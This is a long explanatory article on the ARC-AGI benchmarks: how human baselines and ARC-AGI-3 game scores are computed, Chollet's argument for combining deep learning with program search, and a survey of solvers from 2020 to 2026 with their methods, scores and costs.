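The two-solver requirement is easy to meet. ARC Prize says that about nine or ten people tried each task. Even if only one person in five could solve a task, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten would solve it. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves alone, so the fair comparison is with the 60% to 75% range. A model that scores 80% does better than the average participant, even though it is 20 points below "human level" on a chart that puts humans at 100%.

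The averages probably understate what people can do when they try hard. Chollet and colleagues counted a task as attempted if a participant looked at it for more than five seconds. Participants had a fixed amount of time and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by quickly abandoning hard ones. The study found no clear relationship between success and a person's occupation, programming experience or mathematical background. This supports the claim that the tasks need little specialized knowledge, although the background information was self-reported.

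### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the test-taker all the examples at the start. In 2019 Chollet called this format too limited and suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and receive feedback until it could solve the task reliably. The test-taker's score would be the amount of feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 applies a similar idea to games.

Each game is a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The model is told that it is playing a game and that the goal is to win, but it has to discover what counts as winning. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character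 label instead of a name, because a name might give a hint.

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and a new player would need all four:

- Exploration. The player tries the controls to find out what they do.
- Modelling. It works out how the guards and patrols behave, well enough to predict them.
- Goal-setting. It decides which outcome to aim for.
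- Planning and execution. It finds a safe route and changes it when a prediction fails.

The designers also tried to keep luck and prior practice from helping. Random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the opening levels are deliberately easier, and random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, practical use of the program lengths in Chollet's definition.

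*ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize now states in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private set. The policy may reflect later results, but a developer still can't safely predict a score on the hidden games from a score on the public ones.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score compares the number of moves a system needs with a human baseline. Reasoning between moves costs nothing, since only actions in the game count. At launch, ARC Prize scored each completed level as

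$$S_l=\min\left(1,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where h is the human baseline for level l and a is the number of moves the system made. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system needs 20, the ratio is one half and the score is 25%. A system that needs 100 moves gets 1%, where a simple ratio would give 10%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half marks too generous for a system that needs twice as many moves as a person. A level that the system never finishes scores zero.

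In practice, a completed level could hardly score as low as 1%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, official runs stop a system once it has used five times the human number of moves. A system that finished a level right at that limit would score one twenty-fifth, or 4%, and one that needed 100 moves against a human baseline of 10 would be stopped at 50 and score nothing.

The score for a whole game is an average in which each level counts in proportion to its number:

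$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

Suppose a game has five levels. A system matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 47%, although it finished 80% of the levels. The weighting gives little credit for the tutorial levels, which a system may pass by luck. The total score is the plain average over all games.

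### The human baseline changed in April 2026

In March, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as launch reports such as The Decoder's say. On 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), it became the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 1 to 1.15. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated six days later gives the old definition in its scoring section and the new one in its section on human results.

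ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* currently uses the median number of moves among people who completed a level. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle values. The September 2026 post about GPT-6 Astra refers to this median.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the best possible move count unreachable, so a baseline close to that count partly measured luck. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not score 100%, because nothing offset the weak level. Suppose a system comfortably beats the baseline on the first four of five levels and takes 10% too many moves on the last. It would score 94% under the old limit but 100%, the maximum for any game, under the new one, because its strong levels offset the weak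 one.

ARC Prize says the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. Leading models were scoring below 1% at launch, so an easier baseline could raise their scores only slightly. The effect can be much larger for a system that finishes most levels. If the second-best player needed 10 moves on a level and the median player needed 14, a system that took 14 moves would score 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

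Both baselines include only people who finished the level. In the data for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. A typical participant would therefore score well below 100%, because unfinished levels count as zero. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to guarantee the result. The accusation is too strong, because models finished very few of the levels that ordinary people finished. But the criticism of the 100% figure is fair, because the figure shows that people can complete every game but little about how an average person would score.

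### The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter

A game can last hundreds of moves, and a language model does not automatically retain earlier requests. The harness, the software around the model, determines what information carries over from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model. After each move, the model can carry forward only the notes it wrote in its visible reply. If it works out a rule in its hidden reasoning and doesn't write it down, it may have to discover the rule again.

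The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long.

ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with the memory its developer intended it to have. By default, neither condition gives the model extra tools, such as the ability to run code. The choice of condition matters for learning efficiency because a system that forgets needs more moves to find things out, while a human player keeps their train of thought between moves.

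### What the tests leave out of the definition

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 hold experience fixed by giving every test-taker the same three or so examples per task, so a higher score means a system can learn more kinds of rule from that amount of evidence. These tests can't show whether a system that failed with three examples would have succeeded with four, or whether one that succeeded needed only two. Under Chollet's definition, a system that needed only two would count as more intelligent than one that needed three, other things being equal.

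ARC-AGI-3 measures experience, but only roughly. The 2019 definition counts relevant information that is new to the system, whereas the game score counts every move, including those from which the player learns nothing. The score also doesn't separate the moves used to learn the rules from those the player would need anyway. Suppose a level takes 40 moves for someone who already knows it, 50 for a person seeing it for the first time, and 60 for a system. The system used twice as many extra moves as the person (20 against 10), but it still scores 69%. ARC Prize estimates the shortest possible playthrough for each game, so it could subtract those moves, but the official score doesn't.

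The squared ratio and the limit on high scores don't come from the 2019 formula either. If two systems have negligible priors and one needs twice as much experience as the other, Chollet's formula gives the less efficient system half the other's score, while ARC-AGI-3 gives it a quarter. His formula also has no upper limit. In one run with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed about 52% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, but because ARC-AGI-3 limits high scores, a system only slightly more efficient than the median player could have scored almost the same.

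None of the three versions measures priors. If a developer trains a model on many imitation ARC tasks, the definition would lower the model's score to account for that training, but the test would not.

No version of ARC quantifies generalization difficulty. Chollet acknowledged this in 2019 and hoped to estimate difficulty from how many people fail each task. The human data for ARC-AGI-2 would make a rough estimate possible, but correct answers to hard and easy tasks still count the same. ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight, which rewards a system for combining what it has learned and is closer to Chollet's original idea.

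The definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency never included computation. Since ARC-AGI-2, however, ARC Prize has published the cost of each run alongside the score, because it holds that trying every possibility is not intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it says that action efficiency combines data, time, computation and risk in a single number. Action efficiency does reflect data and risk, since every move reveals something and may lose the game, but it does not reflect computation. A system can simulate thousands of possible games in its reasoning before it makes one move, and the score will count only that move.

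## Why would general intelligence need program search as well as deep learning?

ARC tests whether a system finds the rule, whatever method it uses, but Chollet has had a method in mind since before the first test existed. In *The future of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras blog, he predicted that AI models would come to resemble ordinary computer programs, and that a search process would assemble them from a shared library of reusable parts. He later described the intelligent system in his 2019 definition as "a program-synthesis engine". On this view, the rule behind an ARC puzzle is a short program, and solving the puzzle means finding that program.

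### How a program search works

In program search, a computer starts with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, and looks for a program that turns each input into its output. It usually builds candidates from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations suited to the problem, because a general language such as Python allows too many programs to search.

Suppose the DSL has four operations on lists of numbers: sort from smallest to largest, reverse the order, double every number, and remove the first number. A program is a chain of these operations. The first example turns 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2, and the search goes as follows:

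1. It runs the four one-step programs. None of them gives 6, 4, 2.
2. It runs the 16 two-step programs. "Reverse, then double" works, and so does "double, then reverse".
3. It tries both on a second example, which turns 3, 1, 2 into 6, 4, 2. Both give 4, 2, 6, so it discards them.
4. It runs the 64 three-step programs. Three of them fit both examples. Each one sorts, reverses and doubles, in an order that doesn't affect the result.

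Given the new list 5, 9, 4, 7, each of the three programs returns 18, 14, 10, 8. Each also works on lists of any length, although the search used only two short ones. For an ARC puzzle, the operations might instead find the objects in a grid, mirror a shape, or move an object until it touches another.

The computer tests each candidate by running it, so it doesn't need to judge whether the program looks plausible. But the test covers only the examples. With one example, the search above would have stopped at the wrong rule. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search*, a paper on using a neural network to guide such searches, describes a task whose solution joins the first letter of a name, a full stop and the last word. Most branches of that search lead to programs that fit the example but fail on other names. For instance, a program that always prints "A. Lovelace" would fit an example that starts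 from "Ada Lovelace".

### Why the search gets out of hand

With 100 operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would test them all in under three hours. Six-step programs would take eleven and a half days, and eight-step programs more than 300 years. *AbstractBeam* (2024) calls exhaustive search infeasible for this reason. These figures assume that each step uses only the result of the previous one. If a step can use the original input or any earlier result, there are 120 times as many five-step programs.

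Cheaper hardware hardly helps exhaustive program search. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Knoop estimates that the cost of computation falls by a factor of 100 per decade. With 100 operations to choose from, each extra step multiplies the number of possible programs by 100, so after ten years the same budget would cover programs only one step longer.

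A neural guide helps much more. It is a network that has learned from earlier successful searches which operations tend to come next. If it keeps only the best 5 of the 100 operations at each step, 5⁵, or 3,125, five-step programs remain, about one in three million of the original candidates. But the guide may discard an operation the solution needs. If it keeps the right operation 90% of the time at each step, it has a 59% chance of keeping an entire five-step solution. For a 20-step program, that chance is 12%, and the search still has about 95 trillion candidates. A guide therefore lets the search reach longer programs, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with program length.

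A library of reusable parts makes programs shorter. Suppose a system stores 100 useful five-step combinations as single operations. This doubles its vocabulary to 200 operations, but lets it write certain 20-step programs in four steps. The search then has 1.6 billion candidates instead of 10⁴⁰, and the guide could cut that number to 625. This reduction depends on whether the stored parts suit the next task.

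### Two kinds of abstraction

Chollet bases his case for combining the two methods on a theory of abstraction, the process of ignoring the details of particular cases to keep what they share. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguishes two ways of abstracting.

One kind of abstraction compares things by how similar they are. Chollet calls this value-centric abstraction, and it is what deep learning does. For example, someone who finds many beetles in a garden will group the ones that look alike and form a rough picture of each type. When a new beetle turns up, they match it to the nearest type and guess whether it bites.

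What Chollet calls program-centric abstraction means finding exactly the same structure in different programs. One program might double every number in a list and add up the results, while another squares the numbers before adding them. Their outputs differ, but both change each number and then add. A programmer who notices this can write the shared part once, with a blank for the change. This kind of abstraction can work from as few as two cases, whereas grouping by similarity needs many.

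| | Deep learning | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | The weights of a fixed mathematical function | A program made of separate operations |
| How it learns | Gradient descent: many small adjustments, each reducing the error | Trying candidates and running them |
| What it needs most | Data | Computation |
| What it suits | Perception and intuition | Reasoning and planning |

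The textbook compares the two methods on sorting numbers and recognizing handwritten digits. A network can learn to sort five numbers, but it needs a huge amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort ten. A programmer can write a sorting program in a few lines. To recognize digits, though, a programmer might write thousands of lines of rules and still get one in ten wrong, while a network does better with much less effort.

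Most thinking mixes step-by-step reasoning with intuition. A chess player calculates a few lines of play, but relies on intuition from experience to choose which lines to calculate.

### The system Chollet proposes

Chollet wants to combine deep learning with program search. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, he proposed a system that would write a new program for every task. For an ARC puzzle, one neural network might first turn the coloured cells into a list of objects. Another would suggest operations, which the search would combine into programs and test on the examples. A third could estimate whether a half-finished program was promising or the search should go back.

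After solving several tasks, the system would look for pieces its programs had in common and add them to its library. Every copy of the system could use the library, so no copy would have to solve a problem that another had already solved.

Knoop and Chollet compare the network that guides program search to a map of the Paris metro. Finding a route from a bare list of connections takes a search, but a map shows roughly which way to go. For ARC, they suggest making such a map with a network that places every possible grid at a point in a learned space, where similar grids lie close together. A line from the input grid to the output grid would pass near other grids, which would give the search a rough sequence of intermediate steps to refine.

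Other researchers have combined the two methods on a smaller scale. In *Houdini* (2018), Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues combined gradient descent with a search over programs. They reported that this could work better than purely neural methods when a system had to reuse what it had learned on earlier tasks. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) surveys this work as an emerging field.

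Chollet's argument that general intelligence needs such a combination has four premises:

- New tasks require recombining known parts.
- Recombination is discrete, meaning that it joins exact, separate pieces.
- Gradient descent followed by fixed weights does this poorly.
- Program search with a learned guide does it well.

### Do new tasks require recombination?

Chollet thinks general intelligence needs both because of what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads, and he thinks the world similarly builds endless situations from a fairly small number of basic ideas. For example, a person from the 17th century might use familiar ideas to describe a jet plane as a large metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. The number of possible programs supports his view, since 100 parts can form 10 billion five-step programs, too many for any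 learner to practise them all in advance.

Patel asked Chollet about a rival idea from Trenton Bricken, an earlier guest on the podcast, that intelligence is just memory with many levels of association. On this view, Sherlock Holmes can identify a murderer from a few clues because he has learned very general associations, and perhaps a large enough network could too. Chollet answered that this was a matter of degree, and that a general system needs both memory and the ability to search to some depth. He accepted that people rely on memory most of the time, as when a child learns to add by memorizing a procedure that somebody else worked out.

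The premise is therefore most convincing when applied to the person who first worked out how to add. It is much less clear how often people need to invent something like that in ordinary life.

### Is recombination discrete?

A small change to a program can make it fail. "Sort, reverse, double" solves the list task above, but "reverse, sort, double" returns the numbers in the opposite order. No program lies halfway between the two. Gradient descent finds which small adjustments reduce the error, so it has no gradient to follow when the choice is between two whole operations.

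The best objection to requiring both program search and deep learning comes from Chollet. In a 2024 talk, he said there were exactly two ways to draw analogies, but his book *Deep Learning with Python* describes them as two ends of a spectrum. A smooth function can imitate a discrete program, just as a curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through any set of points. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and proposes that deep learning already performs something like program synthesis with a manageable amount of computation.

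A defender of Chollet can reply that imitation is not exact and that errors add up. A system that gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. That is a handicap, but a system can overcome much of it by checking its work, as people do with long sums on paper. Many tasks do demand exact steps, but that doesn't mean the machine doing them must be built from exact parts.

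### Do trained networks recombine poorly?

Chollet's favourite evidence for the limits of deep learning is addition. According to the textbook, a network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never fully reliable, because it estimates answers from similar sums instead of learning to carry digits. He put language models' accuracy at about 70% when they could not pass the sum to a calculating program.

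Patel objected that networks sometimes do learn the procedure, citing grokking as an example. A network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, may at first memorize the sums it has seen and fail on all the others. With enough further training, it can start to get the unseen sums right too. Patel argued that larger networks might progress from general procedures for one skill to general procedures for learning.

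Chollet called grokking "memorization plus regularization", where regularization means pressure towards simpler solutions. He said that training gradually compresses what the network has stored, and that the shortest program generalizes best. When Patel asked whether that was simply generalization, Chollet agreed that it led to generalization. The exchange weakens his case and is in some tension with his 2019 paper, which argues that the simplest program that fits the training data is often not good enough.

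Grokking happens during training, over many repetitions, whereas a person solving an ARC puzzle has three examples and a few minutes. A network whose weights no longer change can apply the procedures it has learned but, he argued, cannot write a new one.

That last step doesn't follow. A computer chip's circuits are fixed too, yet it can run any program held in its memory. A language model that writes out intermediate results and reads them back has a memory of this kind, so it may carry out a procedure that is not stored in its weights. Chollet partly accepts this in his textbook. He treats chain-of-thought search as a form of test-time adaptation, meaning any method by which a system adjusts itself to the task it is given, and says that OpenAI's o3 model showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence in December 2024. This leaves a narrower premise about models that answer directly from fixed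 weights. The evidence for it is good, since enormous increases in scale barely helped such models on the first ARC test.

### Does guided program search do it well?

Exhaustive search alone could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, which was respectable for such a crude method. Its critics can cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research. He found that researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. In chess and Go, massive search beat programs full of expert knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written rules about words and the human vocal tract.

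Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning, and Chollet's proposal uses both. The essay is often taken as an argument only for ever larger neural networks. Sutton cites computer Go as a success for search and learning, and Chollet cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a precursor of the hybrid he proposes.

The lesson does count against a hand-made DSL. Sutton lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, because their complexity is endless. Objects and symmetry are on Chollet's list of Core Knowledge, and a typical DSL for ARC has operations for both. Program search gets much of its efficiency from this choice of operations, because a well-chosen language excludes most wrong rules before the search begins. Under Chollet's formula, that choice would count as priors.

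His reply is that the library should grow with little or no human involvement. This answers Sutton in principle, but Chollet is describing a library he hopes to build. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests search without such a library. Its program has no neural network and relies on hand-designed pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with an existing neural solver, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the two methods together beat either alone. This modestly supports a hybrid, but the pattern-matchers are the kind of built-in knowledge whose gains Sutton expects to level off.

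Sutton and Chollet also disagree about whether wasting computation matters. Sutton expects computation to become so plentiful that wasteful methods win. Knoop and Chollet estimated that one 2024 solver, which had a language model write 2,048 programs per puzzle, would need more than 100 million per puzzle to beat ARC. They said that success by this method would not quite be AGI, because efficiency is a hallmark of intelligence. This is awkward as a definition, since Chollet's 2019 formula ignores computation, but the practical point about exponential growth is sound.

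### Does the search need a module of its own?

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a hybrid would work. General intelligence *needs* program search only if no other method would work, and a neural network might learn to search without having search built in. Patel's optimistic friends expected reinforcement learning to teach networks to do this, and Chollet called it an empirical question.

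Six months later, Chollet offered an answer, which he presented as speculation. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him as guessing that o3 works by "natural language program search and execution within token space". On this account, the model searches among possible chains of thought, each of which describes in words how to solve the task. If Chollet was right, o3 was already doing program search without a separate symbolic module, meaning a language of exact operations and a search procedure outside the network.

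Two claims therefore need separating. One is that a system facing a new task must put together possible procedures and test them. The other is that it needs an explicit symbolic module to do so. The difference is easiest to see by comparing systems:

| System | What a candidate is | What proposes it | What tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | A program in a DSL | A fixed procedure that lists every program | Running it on the examples |
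| Chollet's proposed system | A program built from a growing library | A search that neural networks guide | Running it on the examples |
| Language model that writes code | A program in Python, for example | The language model | Running it on the examples |
| Reasoning model without tools | A line of reasoning in words | The language model | The model's own further reasoning |

Only the reasoning model lacks an explicit symbolic part. If general intelligence requires search but not a symbolic part, companies scaling up reasoning models may already have the ingredient Chollet thought was missing, and forecasts based on computing power become more credible. If it also requires a symbolic part, these companies may still lack something necessary.

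The human brain is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't strictly require an explicit program search module. Patel pointed out that the brain does any program synthesis through connections between neurons, and Chollet agreed. Chollet also says his comparison of the two kinds of abstraction to the left and right halves of the brain is a metaphor.

Combining deep learning with program search could still be the better way to build a general intelligence. Running a program tests it exactly, while a model that reviews its own reasoning may repeat its mistake. Testing a short program can take a tiny fraction of a second, and a long chain of thought takes far longer. The system can also save what it discovers in a library, whereas a model with fixed weights retains nothing once the conversation ends. These advantages concern efficiency and reliability, and a language model that can write,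 run and save code already gets some of them. Chollet's company has since adopted a more radical aim than this hybrid, replacing the fitted curves of deep learning with short symbolic models, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview.

The claim that new tasks require search has the opposite weakness. It is too easy to defend, because almost any successful chain of thought can be described as a search after the fact. To be useful, the claim must predict that a system that cannot generate and test alternatives will do badly on new tasks, however large it is. Early language models fit that prediction. But the leading entries in the 2024 ARC contest used either search or test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's few examples and need not test any programs. Their success is better evidence that a system must adapt to each new task than that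 it must do so by searching.

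## Which methods have solved ARC puzzles, and how much of each was program search?

The results of ARC solvers help distinguish the need to adapt from the need to search. A solver does explicit program search if it writes candidate programs in a formal language and runs them on a puzzle's examples. By that standard, a program-search solver won the first ARC contest in 2020, and solvers that used test-time training won in 2024 and 2025. When solvers could use commercial language models, those that had the model write and correct programs did at least as well.

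Scores on different sets of ARC tasks are not directly comparable. The annual contest runs on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, where entries have no internet access and so can't call commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the semi-private tasks determine the standings during the contest, and the private tasks determine only the final ranking. ARC Prize also uses the semi-private tasks to test solvers that rely on commercial models. Researchers who test their own solvers usually use the public tasks, which they may have seen while building the solvers.

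### Searching with handmade operations

The winner of the 2020 contest, who competed as icecuber, wrote well over a hundred grid operations by hand, such as cropping a grid or mirroring a shape. The solver applied them in chains of a few steps and kept the chains that reproduced the example outputs. It solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks on ordinary processors, without a neural network.

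Such a solver can express "move red until it touches blue" in one step if its author included that operation, but otherwise it may never find the rule. The 2020 entries together solved 49% of the tasks, more than twice as many as the winner solved alone, which suggests that different authors' operations suited different puzzles. Progress was then slow, and the best score before the 2024 contest was 33% (ARC Prize, 2024).

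### Language models that write programs

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main language model, in place of a handmade list of operations. His solver worked as follows:

1. It showed GPT-4o the puzzle as text and as an image, along with worked solutions to other puzzles.
2. It collected thousands of Python programs that the model proposed for the puzzle.
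3. It ran each program on the examples.
4. It showed the model the most promising failures, with the grids they had produced, and asked for corrections.
5. It took a vote among the best programs to choose its answers.

Greenblatt's solver scored 50% on public tasks, by Greenblatt's own report. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists the solver at 43.0% and its cost at $40,000, without the asterisk that marks public-set scores. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the semi-private tasks when it answered directly, so writing and checking programs accounted for most of the solver's score.

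This method was explicit program search guided by a neural model. The model proposed only programs that looked like sensible solutions, which made it practical to search in Python.

Jeremy Berman improved on this in December 2024 with a genetic algorithm. In each round, his solver scored programs by how well they reproduced the examples and asked a language model to write improved versions of the best ones. ARC Prize lists it at 53.6% for $2,900, about one fourteenth the cost of Greenblatt's run. Berman also used a newer language model, so the search method does not account for all of the improvement.

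### Retraining a network on each puzzle

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights for the puzzle in front of it. With a puzzle of three examples, the process might go like this:

1. The solver hides the output of one example and trains the network to predict it from the other two. Hiding each output in turn gives three exercises.
2. It makes more exercises by rotating and reflecting the whole puzzle, which gives eight versions, and by swapping the colours. With ten colour schemes, there are 240 exercises.
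3. It trains the network briefly on these exercises.
4. The adjusted network predicts the output for the test input.
5. The solver restores the original weights and moves on to the next puzzle.

The ARChitects, a team that used this method in 2024, also compared candidate answers by rotating or recolouring the puzzle together with each answer. They preferred answers to which the network assigned a high probability in every version. This builds in some Core Knowledge by hand, because it assumes that a rule remains equally plausible when the puzzle is rotated or recoloured.

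The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. MindsAI reached 55.5% with its own form of test-time training but was ineligible for the prize because it did not publish its code. ARC Prize was surprised that the best solvers on its public leaderboard made similar progress, even though they could use the largest language models and about 1,000 times as much computation.

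Berman's 53.6% and the ARChitects' 53.5% come from different hidden sets, but they are close enough to treat the two methods as about equally accurate. The ARChitects' neural method used a much smaller budget.

*ARC Prize 2025* classes test-time training as a kind of program refinement because the adjusted weights represent a program for solving one task. This stretches the term too far. Gradient descent adjusts one set of weights in small steps, whereas program search compares separate candidates and can reject any that gets an example wrong. If adjusting weights counted as program search, all deep learning would too, and the claim that deep learning needs program search would be meaningless.

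### Induction and transduction

A solver can write down a rule and apply it, which ARC researchers call induction, or predict the answer directly, which they call transduction. In the puzzle where a red object moves towards a blue one, an inductive solver would write a program that moves the red object until it touches the blue one, while a transductive solver would predict the finished grid.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two neural models with the same architecture on the same artificial puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to predict grids. The two models solved quite different tasks. The program-writing model did better when a puzzle required exact calculation or combined several ideas, while the grid-predicting model did better when the rule depended on a loose visual impression that is hard to put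 into code.

Li and colleagues also combined the two methods, trying induction first and using transduction only when no program fitted the examples. They chose this order because an inductive solver can test its program on the examples, and so can usually detect failure, while a transductive solver has no separate rule to test. The combination solved more tasks than either model alone.

This is the clearest evidence that explicit programs add something to neural networks, because the models compared had the same architecture and training puzzles. The boundary between the methods is blurred, though, because Li and colleagues used Python programs to generate the artificial puzzles, so even the model that never wrote code had learned from the output of programs.

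### The 2025 contest

Scores fell sharply when the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2. The leading teams on the private set in 2025 were NVARC with 24.03%, the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%.

None of the three relied on a search over explicit programs. The NVARC team, two NVIDIA employees, started from the ARChitects' 2024 method and a 4-billion-parameter language model. In *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, Sorokin and Puget also list a multi-stage process for generating artificial puzzles and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network. NVIDIA describes the team's 24.03% as a public leaderboard score, but *ARC Prize 2025* records it as the private score.

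The ARChitects' 2024 model wrote out a grid one piece at a time, like text. They replaced it with a model that fills in the cells in any order and then goes back over its answer.

NVARC's run cost about $0.20 per task. That figure leaves out the work of generating artificial puzzles and training on them beforehand.

### Very small networks

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, uses no pretrained language model. It starts with random weights and trains on a single puzzle. It looks for the shortest description from which a small network can reproduce the puzzle, and finding that description also produces the answer. A program search that tries short programs first also favors simple rules, but CompressARC uses only gradient descent and never branches into alternatives.

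The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) learns from many puzzles at once. It starts with a guess at the answer and a separate set of working values. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working values several times and then revises its guess. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained an ordinary small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on all the public examples at test time, with the answers to the test grids hidden. Each puzzle had its own learned label, so one network could store many different rules.

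*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes an experiment that began as an evolutionary search for the right grid, with a network meant to guide it. This approach worked less well than the researchers had hoped, but the model they had built to generate candidate grids turned out to be good at solving the puzzles.

| Solver | Adjustable weights | ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | ARC-AGI-2 | Computation |
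|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | About 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% | $252 for the ARC-AGI-2 run |
| Vakde's transformer | Not given | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card, for $0.67 |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | About 76% | About 17% | A little over 4 hours on one data-centre chip |

CompressARC scored 20% without a list of operations, matching the winning score of 2020, though on public instead of private tasks. Its network structure does build in some knowledge, since it treats symmetrical versions of a grid alike. The larger scores are less impressive than they look, because Cognizant's result is the company's own claim and every solver in the table did much worse on ARC-AGI-2.

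### Propose, check and revise

*ARC Prize 2025* named the refinement loop as the theme of that year. In a refinement loop, a system produces a candidate, gets feedback on what is wrong with it, and uses that feedback to make a better one. Greenblatt's and Berman's solvers already worked this way in 2024.

Eric Pang's solver evolved Python programs and added useful pieces to a library as it went, which makes it one of the closest working versions of the system Chollet had proposed. Berman's 2025 solver instead evolved instructions in English, so only Pang's is explicit program search in the strict sense. English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes. A computer runs a Python program exactly, so Pang's solver could check its work more reliably.

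SOAR, another solver from that year, improved the language model guiding its search by retraining it on programs the model had produced in earlier searches. It did this without human-made solutions or a handmade DSL.

Poetiq, an AI company, applied the loop to commercial models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's software has a model write code for each task, runs the code, checks the result and fixes errors, then combines several independent attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task without the loop and 54% at $31 per task with it.

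The model itself supplied more than half of that final score. ARC Prize noted that a refinement loop helps only when the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the subject, and that the refinement systems it had seen were specialized for particular kinds of task. Responding to a similar criticism, Poetiq said its ARC solver is specialized but the system behind it is general.

In January 2026 Johan Land, an independent developer, raised the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score to 72.9% at about $39 per task. His solver ran many approaches on top of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and other commercial models, then selected among their answers. The score is for the whole ensemble, so it doesn't show how much the written programs contributed.

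Commercial models soon passed it without such a solver. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### AlexNot

AlexNot, which Case and Danger built without a neural network, searches for the program that compresses a puzzle best, favoring programs that are short and leave few errors to correct. It starts with candidate programs, varies them, and keeps the better ones, using pattern-matchers to help choose which changes to try. It finds a range of plausible programs and estimates how likely each is.

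AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%). Case and Danger call this comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, but the comparison favors AlexNot because developers can study the public tasks. AlexNot cost $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. On the contest's computers, it processes all 240 semi-private and private tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the allotted time for a neural solver.

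Case and Danger used that time to run NVARC, the neural solver that contributed to their combined score of 31.53%. That score is probably from the semi-private set, given how the contest works. Since each test grid allows two attempts, one way to combine two solvers is to submit one answer from each. If one solves 24% of tasks and the other 13%, together they could solve between 24%, if the weaker one adds nothing, and 37%, if they never solve the same task. The combined score is near the middle of that range, which suggests that the two methods have different strengths.

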